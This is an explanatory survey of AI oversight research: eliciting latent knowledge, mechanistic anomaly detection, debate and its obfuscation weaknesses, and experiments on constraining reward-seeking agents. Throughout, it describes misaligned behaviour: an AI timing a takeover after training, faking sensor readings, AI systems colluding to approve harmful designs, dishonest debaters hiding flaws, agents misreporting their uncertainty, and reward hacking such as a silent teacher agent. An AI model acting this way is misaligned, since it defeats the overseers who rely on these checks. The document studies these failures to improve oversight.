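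Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding out what the model represents. *ARC's first technical report* (2021) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An obvious approach is to train the model to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" and reward correct answers wherever people know the truth. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from the limited evidence.

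Both give correct answers whenever the human judge would be right, so rewarding correct answers in those cases cannot separate them. They differ when the camera images are misleading. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers two worlds with identical camera images, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator gives the same answers in both. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that a training strategy that does not favour some robustly capable agents over others is not guaranteed to produce an honest one, even if every evaluation during training is correct.

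*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to avoid relying on the model's answers. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described it in the center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). The overseer first collects cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. Researchers then try to explain, in terms of the model's weights and the properties of its inputs, why the model predicts the image of a diamond in those cases. When the model predicts that image for a new plan, the detector tests whether the same explanation applies.

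In Christiano's example, a video image of a diamond normally stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the robber noted the diamond's appearance and built something to match it. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not fit the normal explanation, which relies on the atoms staying in place despite small disturbances. The swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave an identical arrangement behind.

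For the formal version, let f(x) be a number computed from the model's output on input x, such as the probability it gives to the diamond appearing safe. Over the reference set, f varies around its average E[f], and some set of reasons explains that variation. On a new input x\*, the output deviates from the average by

f(x\*) − E[f].

The detector has to estimate how much of this deviation the normal reasons explain. Suppose f averages 60% over the reference cases and is 99% for a new plan. If better locks and more guards, working as they did in the reference cases, explain 4 of the 39 percentage points of difference, the other 35 come from something new and the detector flags the plan.

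Detecting abnormal behaviour differs from detecting odd inputs because, as Christiano points out, a model can behave abnormally on an ordinary input and normally on a strange one. If a model has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than it has seen before, the input is new, but Xu would not want it flagged as long as the model adds by the same method. The loan reviewer's secret code is the opposite case, because the text is ordinary but the process behind it is abnormal. To catch it, a detector would need reference cases from before the model learned the code.

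Developers also have practical reasons to look inside models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry that models' written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The company found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

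The method might also catch a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm. Filan suggested an AI whose training covers only the first 40 days, and which checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50. Xu replied that any good explanation of its behaviour in training has to include that the date check always came out the same way. On day 50 it comes out differently, so the detector can flag this before anybody knows what the AI will do next. But Xu acknowledged that the same rule would flag a harmless system that had seen only dates before 2023 and then met one from 2024.

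### New reasons that are good

A detector needs a rule for deciding which reasons are normal, and people may be unable to label them one by one. Christiano's proposal requires only an upper limit, ε, on how often bad reasons operate in the reference set. Any collection of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour counts as "plausibly good". For each new case, the detector searches for a plausibly good collection that fails to explain it, and flags the case if it finds one.

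Suppose the diamond appears safe in the reference cases for three reasons. Nobody tries to steal it in 95% of them, guards stop a thief in 4.99%, and undiscovered tampering accounts for the other 0.01%. The overseer sets ε at 0.1%. The detector can leave out tampering and still explain 99.99% of the cases, so it flags any new case that depends on tampering. It cannot leave out the guards, because the remaining reasons would cover only about 95%. Cases in which guards stop a thief therefore pass, although nobody specified that guards are good and tampering is bad.

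Suppose a guard dog scared off the thief in 0.05% of the reference cases. The detector can leave the dog out of its explanation too, so it flags the dog along with the tampering. Christiano recognizes that if the reference cases include no robberies, the detector may also flag a clever new defence, just as it would a hacked camera. Like the widget inspector, the detector measures resemblance, but it compares reasons instead of appearances. It can find harm that looks ordinary from outside, but the unfamiliar reasons it flags may be good ones.

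This would be the usual situation in work on unsolved problems. In a comment on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a reader, Vaniver, pointed out that a new cancer drug cannot work "for the normal reason" because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano answered that the overseer wants the patient to *appear* healthy for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but the patient can *be* healthy for an abnormal reason. The detector should therefore check the link between the patient's health and the evidence of it, not how the AI made the patient healthy.

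Xu described to Filan how this might work with two sensors, a camera and a scale. Suppose the diamond is present half the time in training, so each sensor registers a diamond in half the cases. If the sensors were independent, both would register one in a quarter of the cases, but they do so in half, because the diamond causes both readings. Very occasionally, random faults trigger both sensors at once.

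After training, a robber appears for the first time, and the AI can pull any of five levers for $1 each. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale register a diamond. Faking both readings costs $2 and building the wall costs $3, so an AI that chose actions only by their readings and price would fake the readings. A simple detector would flag both plans because both are new.

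In ARC's refinement, the detector flags an action if it can explain each reading separately while leaving the agreement between them unexplained. It flags the fake because the fourth lever explains the camera reading and the fifth explains the scale reading, and it can leave out the coincidence of two false readings because such coincidences were too rare in training to matter. The wall passes because both readings then depend on the diamond being there, and the detector can't leave out the link from the diamond to both sensors, which explains nearly all the agreement in training.

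Filan objected that a capable AI's intention to fake the diamond would be a single cause of both readings, just as the diamond is. Xu replied that the explanation would have to include the separate steps the AI took to manipulate each sensor, though he called this part of the theory confusing. A plan with no separate steps, such as bribing the one guard who reports both readings, would be harder to catch. Christiano had written in 2022 that whether this approach worked would depend on details of the theory that ARC had yet to work out.

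### Trusted cases and adequate explanations

All of this assumes that the reference cases are clean. Xu argued that if a system has acted a million times without a catastrophe, its rate of catastrophe cannot be much higher than one in a million. At a rate of three in a million, a system would get through a million actions without a catastrophe only about 5% of the time. But the inference requires that future cases come from the same distribution and that people would have noticed any catastrophe in the sample. Overseers cannot meet the second condition for actions they cannot evaluate. They could restrict the reference set to cases simple enough to check, but the detector would then probably flag much of the difficult work they wanted the system to do.

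Xu himself asked how anyone could know that the clean set was clean. As one possibility, he suggested starting from a randomly initialized network, which is too incoherent to hack any sensors. Researchers could then test whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason under the trained system as under the random one. He added that he did not fully understand this part of the problem.

A detector could also fail by not flagging an abnormal action. In the discussion of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma suggested that the normal explanation might still fit after the diamond had gone. The model might have an alien concept that matches our idea of a persisting object throughout training but differs from it in some strange case, which a clever robber exploits. Christiano replied that he could not see how to construct such a case. He argued that some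 definite event must be producing the image, and that the detector only needs one explanation that covers the training cases and fails on the new one. He asked for a concrete counterexample. Kumar responded that the proposal looked unfalsifiable, because a counterexample would need the model to know that the diamond was unsafe while the usual explanation still applied, and those conditions conflict.

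This dispute is hard to settle without a definition of "explanation", and Christiano wrote in a 2022 post that ARC did not yet have an adequate one. ARC's main candidate was the heuristic argument, which gives an estimate rather than a proof and typically treats quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related.

Number theory has a simple example of one output with two distinct reasons behind it. A basic test for whether n is prime checks whether xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n. Every prime passes for every x, but so do 561 (3 × 11 × 17) and other rare composites called Carmichael numbers. A modest change to the test distinguishes them from primes. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that whenever he knew of two clearly distinct mechanisms behind one output, he also knew of an efficient way to tell them apart, and he invited counterexamples.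 His examples are all computations that people already understand well, so they provide limited evidence about large neural networks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to more basic questions. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards a more concrete goal: understanding a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random samples. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano puts the odds at less than even that researchers can feasibly find good explanations of neural networks. Detectors can still work without a finished theory. *Mechanistic Anomaly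 Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that some detectors based on internal features discriminate well on certain tasks, though not on all.

### Responding to a flag

Even a perfect detector of abnormal reasons would leave the overseer to decide what to do next. If a system turns against its developers, Christiano suggests shutting it down and retraining it on the case that triggered the flag. He concedes that this may be inadequate when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or because people may be unable to supervise the flagged case adequately. Like patching a reward, retraining requires an overseer who can tell what the system should have done.

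Investigation has the same requirement, but it can take less work over time. Xu described a process in which people inspect each new mechanism and add the harmless ones to an approved list. Each approval then covers every later case of the same kind, even if the approval was a mistake. Xu expected the process to suit a world that changes slowly, in which the AI doesn't need to take novel actions that people cannot understand. In *returning to arc*, Christiano expects even optimists about monitoring to agree that it fails once people cannot recognize malicious behaviour "even if pointed out to them". AI assistants could point out such behaviour, but people might then be unable to tell a real warning from a false alarm.

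A system can also respond to its own uncertainty. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), Plaut proposes training agents to recognize unfamiliar situations, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives. His example is a coffee-making robot that trained only on uncluttered counters and now finds a vase in the way. Its training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, so it needs more information. Constant human supervision would provide this, but there are too few people and they react too slowly. If robots ask only when they are uncertain, one person might supervise many of them.

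Plaut supports this with a theorem about an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. In his first example, an agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Trial and error is useless here because the agent may learn which is which too late. Plaut and his co-authors then add a mentor who demonstrates the right action on request, and prove that an agent can perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help at a rate that falls towards zero. The proof assumes that lessons carry over between similar situations and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In his group's experiments with a video game, several standard detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random.

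Another of the group's theorems covers agents that have nobody to ask. At each step, the agent either acts, which may earn a positive reward or a very negative one, or abstains, which always earns zero. The agent can approach the best achievable average reward by exploring cautiously in situations close to familiar ones and abstaining elsewhere, provided that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar and that situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

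The zero is a crucial assumption because it means that declining to act never hurts anyone, when often it does. A surgical robot that stops after the first incision leaves the patient with an open wound, and a car that halts in a fast lane is a hazard. In Xu's example, an AI must do something unprecedented to deflect a meteor, and waiting for approval could let the meteor hit. Frequent false alarms make this problem worse. If the system in the base-rate example paused at each of its 10,094 flags, and one pause in a hundred did as much damage as a harmful action, the pauses would cause about 101 harms while preventing 95.

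Quitting does less harm when the task is optional. Plaut's group tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers, and told them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to act safely. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, the experiment could not separate the effect of quitting from the effect of reminding a model to be careful, and another language model scored the results.

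Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends the method as part of training, to produce an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask, not to catch one that is already hostile. Even a cooperative agent needs a capable mentor, because the mentor theorem guarantees only performance close to the mentor's. Where the mentor cannot tell a good action from a bad one, the agent may do little better than the mentor's guess.

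## Theory: how a weaker judge could assess a stronger system

An imitator that asks for help and a detector that raises a flag both pass the difficult case to a person. If that person cannot judge it alone, the remaining option is to help them. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable system. How far these methods can work depends partly on how much easier it is to judge work than to produce it.

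### Is judging easier than producing?

Most people can check a completed sudoku in a minute, though filling it in may take them an hour. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that checking is no longer easier in this way for the AI outputs that would matter most. A powerful AI searches through options that people never consider, and its outputs act on a world that people only partly understand. If a plan relies on something only the AI has discovered, people cannot work out everything the plan will do from what they know. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study the correct design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because it relies on physics they have not learned.

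Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this view is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of practical research and development, but added that his main hopes for AI safety do not depend on this. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* lists the same principle among its five reasons and applies it to safety research.

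The air conditioner gives some support to both sides, because people know where to look for a benefit they asked for, but harm can turn up anywhere. A thirteenth-century owner could not have explained the machine but would have felt the cold air as soon as it ran. The same owner would never have noticed that an early refrigerant damages the ozone layer. Chemists recognized this only in the 1970s, more than forty years after manufacturers adopted the refrigerant.

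In science, too, a referee can assess in hours a paper that took months to write, yet whole fields have built for years on findings that later failed to replicate. Most of the scientists involved were not trying to fool anyone, and a system trained to win approval is harder to assess. A reviewer who approves one bad plan in a thousand does well when plans arrive at random, but training can select for the bad plans that the reviewer approves.

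### Splitting a judgement into parts

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how people can supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They cannot demonstrate a simulated robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good one. For the hardest tasks, people cannot evaluate the answers. Several proposals for supervising these tasks replace a judgement that is too hard for people with smaller ones they can make.

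In *iterated amplification*, a person breaks a question into smaller questions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly, so that it can handle larger pieces in the next round. Suppose the question is which of 64 holiday destinations would suit a traveller best, and the person can compare only two at a time. The system names the best of the first 32 and the best of the other 32, and the person chooses between them. Splitting each half in the same way reduces the whole problem to comparisons between pairs, and the best destination must win six of them. Errors accumulate, so if each comparison is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the best destination has about a 94% chance of winning all six.

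In *recursive reward modelling*, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers train AI assistants to help a person evaluate another AI system. To reward a system that designs computer chips, for example, the person needs to know how fast a design runs, how hot it gets and whether an attacker could exploit it. Developers first train an assistant to answer each question, which is easier to supervise than chip design as a whole. The person then uses the assistants' reports to judge the design.

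In their basic forms, both methods need a person who knows which smaller questions to ask. If nobody thinks to ask whether the chip reveals its encryption keys through its power use, no assistant will check. Debate rewards a second AI system for finding what the person missed.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues propose a debate between two AI systems. Both see a question and state an answer, then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, and since only one can, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

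In an informal example of a debate, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may favour Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again, so the debate should end only when one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge hears one line of argument and doesn't have to consider everything relevant to the choice.

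An example with numbers shows more exactly how a debate narrows. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The correct answer is 18, but Alice says 19. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and because her two counts have to add up to 19, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and so on:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
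|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 and 8 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 and 4 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | |

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and whether 51 is prime. Since 51 = 3 × 17, it is not prime, and Bob wins. Wherever Alice had put the false count, it would have led to a single number. If she had said 18 and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. A range up to a trillion would need only 40 halvings, but Bob has to know the true count for every range Alice offers.

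Go works similarly. A novice who could not have judged Move 37 can still count the score after two strong programs have played the game out from there.

### What a limited judge can decide in principle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, to measure the power of debate. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The questions this judge can answer alone make up the class P. If an AI supplies a solution for the judge to check, like the completed sudoku, the judge can settle every question in the class NP. With two opposed debaters, it can also settle questions of the form "Is there a statement by Alice that wins for every reply by Bob?" Each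 further statement in the debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question.

If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The computation may take very long, because a computer with n bits of memory can pass through 2ⁿ different states before it repeats one. Examples of problems in PSPACE include counting the primes below an n-bit number and playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns.

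The main theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both debaters gives the right answer. The proof uses the standard result that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" claims. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob the "for every" choices.

A long computation shows why the limit is on memory rather than time. Suppose a program uses little memory but runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, too many for the judge to follow. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this within the half Bob chose, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

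Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake in its small part of the work.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, which can give the dishonest one an advantage. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

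Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. An honest debater can run a test that quickly proves the number is not prime without finding any factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and supports this with two subclaims, that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one subclaim is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which one could factor the number. Bob could win the prime-counting debate because he knew every count. Here the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

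Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble, because a judge could see that factoring is much harder than following the other proof. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 sound steps, and a dishonest one has 999 sound steps and one flawed step. A judge who checks one step of the dishonest argument at random will miss the flaw 99.9% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 950 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

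They also give a general method for constructing such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support the desired answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if that answer is wrong. After ten such choices, the chance that all ten subclaims are true is about 1 in 1,000. The debater therefore almost certainly has at least one false subclaim that supports the answer, without knowing which one it is.

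Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, overseers can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. That excludes much of what experts know. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence in a claim even when the expert can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Two protocols for limited debaters

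*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, so if a language model drafted a long legal contract, human raters would have to read only a fixed number of sentences. The RSA-2048 trick fails under these rules because Alice would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would be impossibly long.

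The theorems represent human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that returns an answer to each question. The answers are fixed in the simplest version, but in another they vary at random with a stable probability, like the votes of raters who disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and leaves out one study because she estimates that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

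This version also needs a limit, K, on how sensitive the conclusion is to people's opinions. If every rater probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most Kδ. The number of judgements needed grows with K². Even with K = 1, settling one disputed step takes roughly 20 million samples of human judgement under the constants in the published protocol.

The protocol assumes that people could check the entire argument given enough time, and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful AI might reach conclusions for which there is no argument of manageable length that people could check.

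*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to narrowing the dispute step by step, but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true and doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains points if she is right and loses points if she is wrong. The process repeats on the chosen subclaim until a human judges the last one.

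Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so her average gain is zero. She can gain on average only if she knows something that Bob's estimates don't reflect, so an error that she can't locate no longer helps her.

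These rules make some honest arguments harder to defend. A dishonest Bob can set the probability of every subclaim slightly too low, which loses him few points but casts serious doubt on a conclusion that needs all of them. The theorem therefore requires the honest argument to be *stable*: if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof with 1,000 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error at each step can be enough to guarantee an error somewhere.

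An honest Alice can win on average against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. If she has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her conclusion even when it is true. Long mathematical proofs are often unstable because they depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof.

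The theorem's safety guarantee is that some Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a small average gain, using computation comparable to hers. "Comparable" allows for a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For q = 10, that is about a billion. The proof constructs this Bob by a method that requires the true answers, so developers could not use it and would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator. The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so individual verdicts can still be wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier definition of stability that made the main theorem wrong.

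### Computation or learned facts?

All these theorems treat the AI's advantage over the judge as one of computing power. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) suggest that the advantage is more likely to come mainly from facts about the world that the AI has learned and people have not. A widely held thesis in computer science is that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any machine that physics allows. If that is true, they argue, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. When an AI such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold seems to solve such problems, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces.

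Lechner and colleagues offer this argument as motivation and do not prove it. The argument is also compatible with an AI having a very large advantage in computation. Without solving any problem that is hard in the technical sense, an AI might do in an hour what would take a person centuries, and that could easily make its actions impossible for people to evaluate. Learned facts pose a separate difficulty for debate. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalizing from data, and they see debate as a way to verify the first kind. A system trained on a million medical scans might recognize a tumour from a pattern without any argument for its diagnosis, so its opponent would have no chain of steps to challenge.

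The theorems in the paper are about debaters who have to learn from the verdicts how the judge decides. One example shows that training each debater to minimize its own worst-case losses can fail. In the worst case, one debater, Bob, faces an argument he cannot refute in every round, so giving up is as good as any other strategy. The other debater, Alice, has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with a wrong answer and a weak argument. If she does and Bob has given up, she wins every round and never learns the truth. Counting only the rounds that Bob could have won fixes this example. In another example, opposed debaters can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

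Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers should explore cooperating debaters. However, these debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and an overseer who could count on that would have much less need for a debate.

### Mistaken judges, values and the future

A judge's errors can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any number d, there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn from a reliable judge while making d mistakes, but where k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d.

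Random errors are easier to correct than shared ones. If five judges each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five share a misconception, adding more judges who share it does not help. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that human raters' errors are systematic and predictable, so a system that learns from their ratings learns to exploit those errors. Debaters also influence which question finally reaches the judge, so a judge who is wrong about one question in 10,000 may be wrong far more often if a debater can steer towards that question.

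Irving and colleagues worry particularly about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They suggest choosing better judges, training them, or using debate only on questions where people judge well. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for a human who sometimes carries out a check incorrectly. The guarantees require upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out a check incorrectly. These limits would be hard to establish for actions people cannot evaluate, because measuring the errors requires knowing the right verdicts.

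The theorems also assume that the debaters are rivals. Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate instead. For example, a system that produced a harmful design could offer the system checking it a share of the gains for approving it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters who keep to their task may cause harm by disclosing information in the transcript that they should not.

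Questions of value do not fit the model well, because the oracle has an answer, or a stable probability of giving a particular answer, before the debate begins, and people may not. In Armstrong's example of semi-sentient teddy bears, debaters could help establish what the toys feel and what the law allows. But whether making them is acceptable depends on preferences that most people have not yet formed, and the debate might shape those preferences.

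Predictions are also difficult to judge because their outcomes can't yet be checked. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed, and the long-term effects of a plan are similarly hidden when an overseer has to approve it. The debaters could argue about a simulation of the future, but if each step involves chance, a dishonest debater can choose a slightly lucky outcome every time. Each step then looks plausible, although the final result is extremely unlikely. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this by using random numbers to which both debaters contribute. It still needs an agreed way to estimate the probabilities at each step, which people may not have for an unprecedented plan. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. The overseer would then know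 that the plan's effects are unknown, but would still have to decide whether to allow it.

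## Experiments on restricting agents to familiar or approved behaviour

The theorems about staying close to familiar behaviour describe idealized imitators and optimizers, and real training can turn out better or worse than they predict. Several groups have trained agents under such restrictions. In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the true objective and hid it from the agent, so they could measure whether the agent's behaviour was good as well as whether it was familiar. An overseer who cannot evaluate an agent's actions cannot measure how good they are, so it matters where each experiment relied on knowing the true objective.

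### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument that a reward-seeking agent can stay close to an imitation of people while behaving very differently from those people. They used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, which can write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to play the teacher, while Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, another program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

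The usual KL penalty was hard to tune. It no longer constrained the agent once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, but under a larger penalty the agent never learned anything useful. The researchers therefore built the teacher so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over an episode could not exceed a fixed budget, which was 10 nats for some teachers and 20 for others.

The teachers learned to send empty messages, which tend to draw empty replies that the scoring program treated as neutral and scored 0.5. A cheerful reply would score higher, but empty messages and replies use so few tokens that many more exchanges fit into an episode. Suppose a normal exchange takes 60 tokens and scores 0.9, while an empty one takes 10 tokens and scores 0.5. An episode then has room for four normal exchanges, which score 3.6 in total, or 25 empty ones, which score 12.5. The 20-nat teachers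 also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for even more replies.

The teacher could also stay silent with little KL divergence from Mixtral. The first few empty messages used up much of the budget because Mixtral considered them unlikely. After several of them, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so further empty messages added almost no divergence. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer watching only the per-token figure would have thought that the teacher was becoming more like Mixtral.

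An agent with a budget of 10 nats can make a pattern certain if the pattern's base probability is at least 1 in e¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, although it was within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

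Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. It judged the 10-nat teachers better than untrained Mixtral in 15.3% of pairs and the 20-nat teachers better than untrained Mixtral in 11.3%. It preferred the 20-nat teachers to the 10-nat teachers in only 17.7% of pairs, so more room to optimize led to worse teaching. GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but even a weak judge can recognize that a silent teacher is teaching badly.

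The experiment did not test the step of the theory in which a plan counts as simple because it maximizes reward. Silence was probably the highest-scoring strategy available, but it would be simple even if it earned no reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they considered their models and training too weak to produce the full failure that the theorem predicts.

### Imitating the best demonstrations

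A quantilizer limits rare actions much more tightly than a KL budget does. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simple games whose stated rewards differed from their true objectives. In the first, a car in a valley was meant to reach a finish line quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right, and an ordinary reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing. In the second, a one-legged robot was meant to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the learner fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers and could score indefinitely.

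Carey's quantilizers ranked human demonstrations by the stated reward and imitated only the top fraction. They did better on the true objective than the reinforcement learners in all three games. Plain imitation of all the demonstrations is a more demanding comparison, because it also avoided the worst behaviour. Only the strictest quantilizer clearly beat it, and only in the hopping game. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse.

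One likely difficulty is a shortage of data. The theory assumes that the quantilizer can sample from the full distribution of human behaviour, but Carey had only a limited number of recorded games. Pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied, had 380, so a quantilizer that imitates the best eighth has about 48 to learn from.

### Familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar states

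An agent can take actions that are each close to what people do and still reach states that no demonstrator reached. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this with a simulated diabetic patient whose insulin is controlled by an agent. The true objective is the patient's health, but the stated reward prioritises saving money on insulin. One trained policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions looked almost the same, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

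Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize differences in a policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with *χ² divergence* (chi-squared). If μ is the occupancy measure of the trained policy and β that of the base policy, then

χ² = the average of (μ/β − 1) over what the trained policy does.

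The χ² divergence grows with the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, not with the logarithm of that ratio as KL divergence does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² divergence of 99 from its base policy. Another policy with the same χ² divergence can take a 1 in 10,000 action at most about 10% of the time, and a one in a billion action at most about 0.03% of the time. Under the KL limit that corresponds to the same quantilizer, the maximums are 57% and 25%.

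Their theorem assumes that the stated reward has a correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. If the trained policy gains G standard deviations of stated reward over the base policy, it gains at least

(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²))

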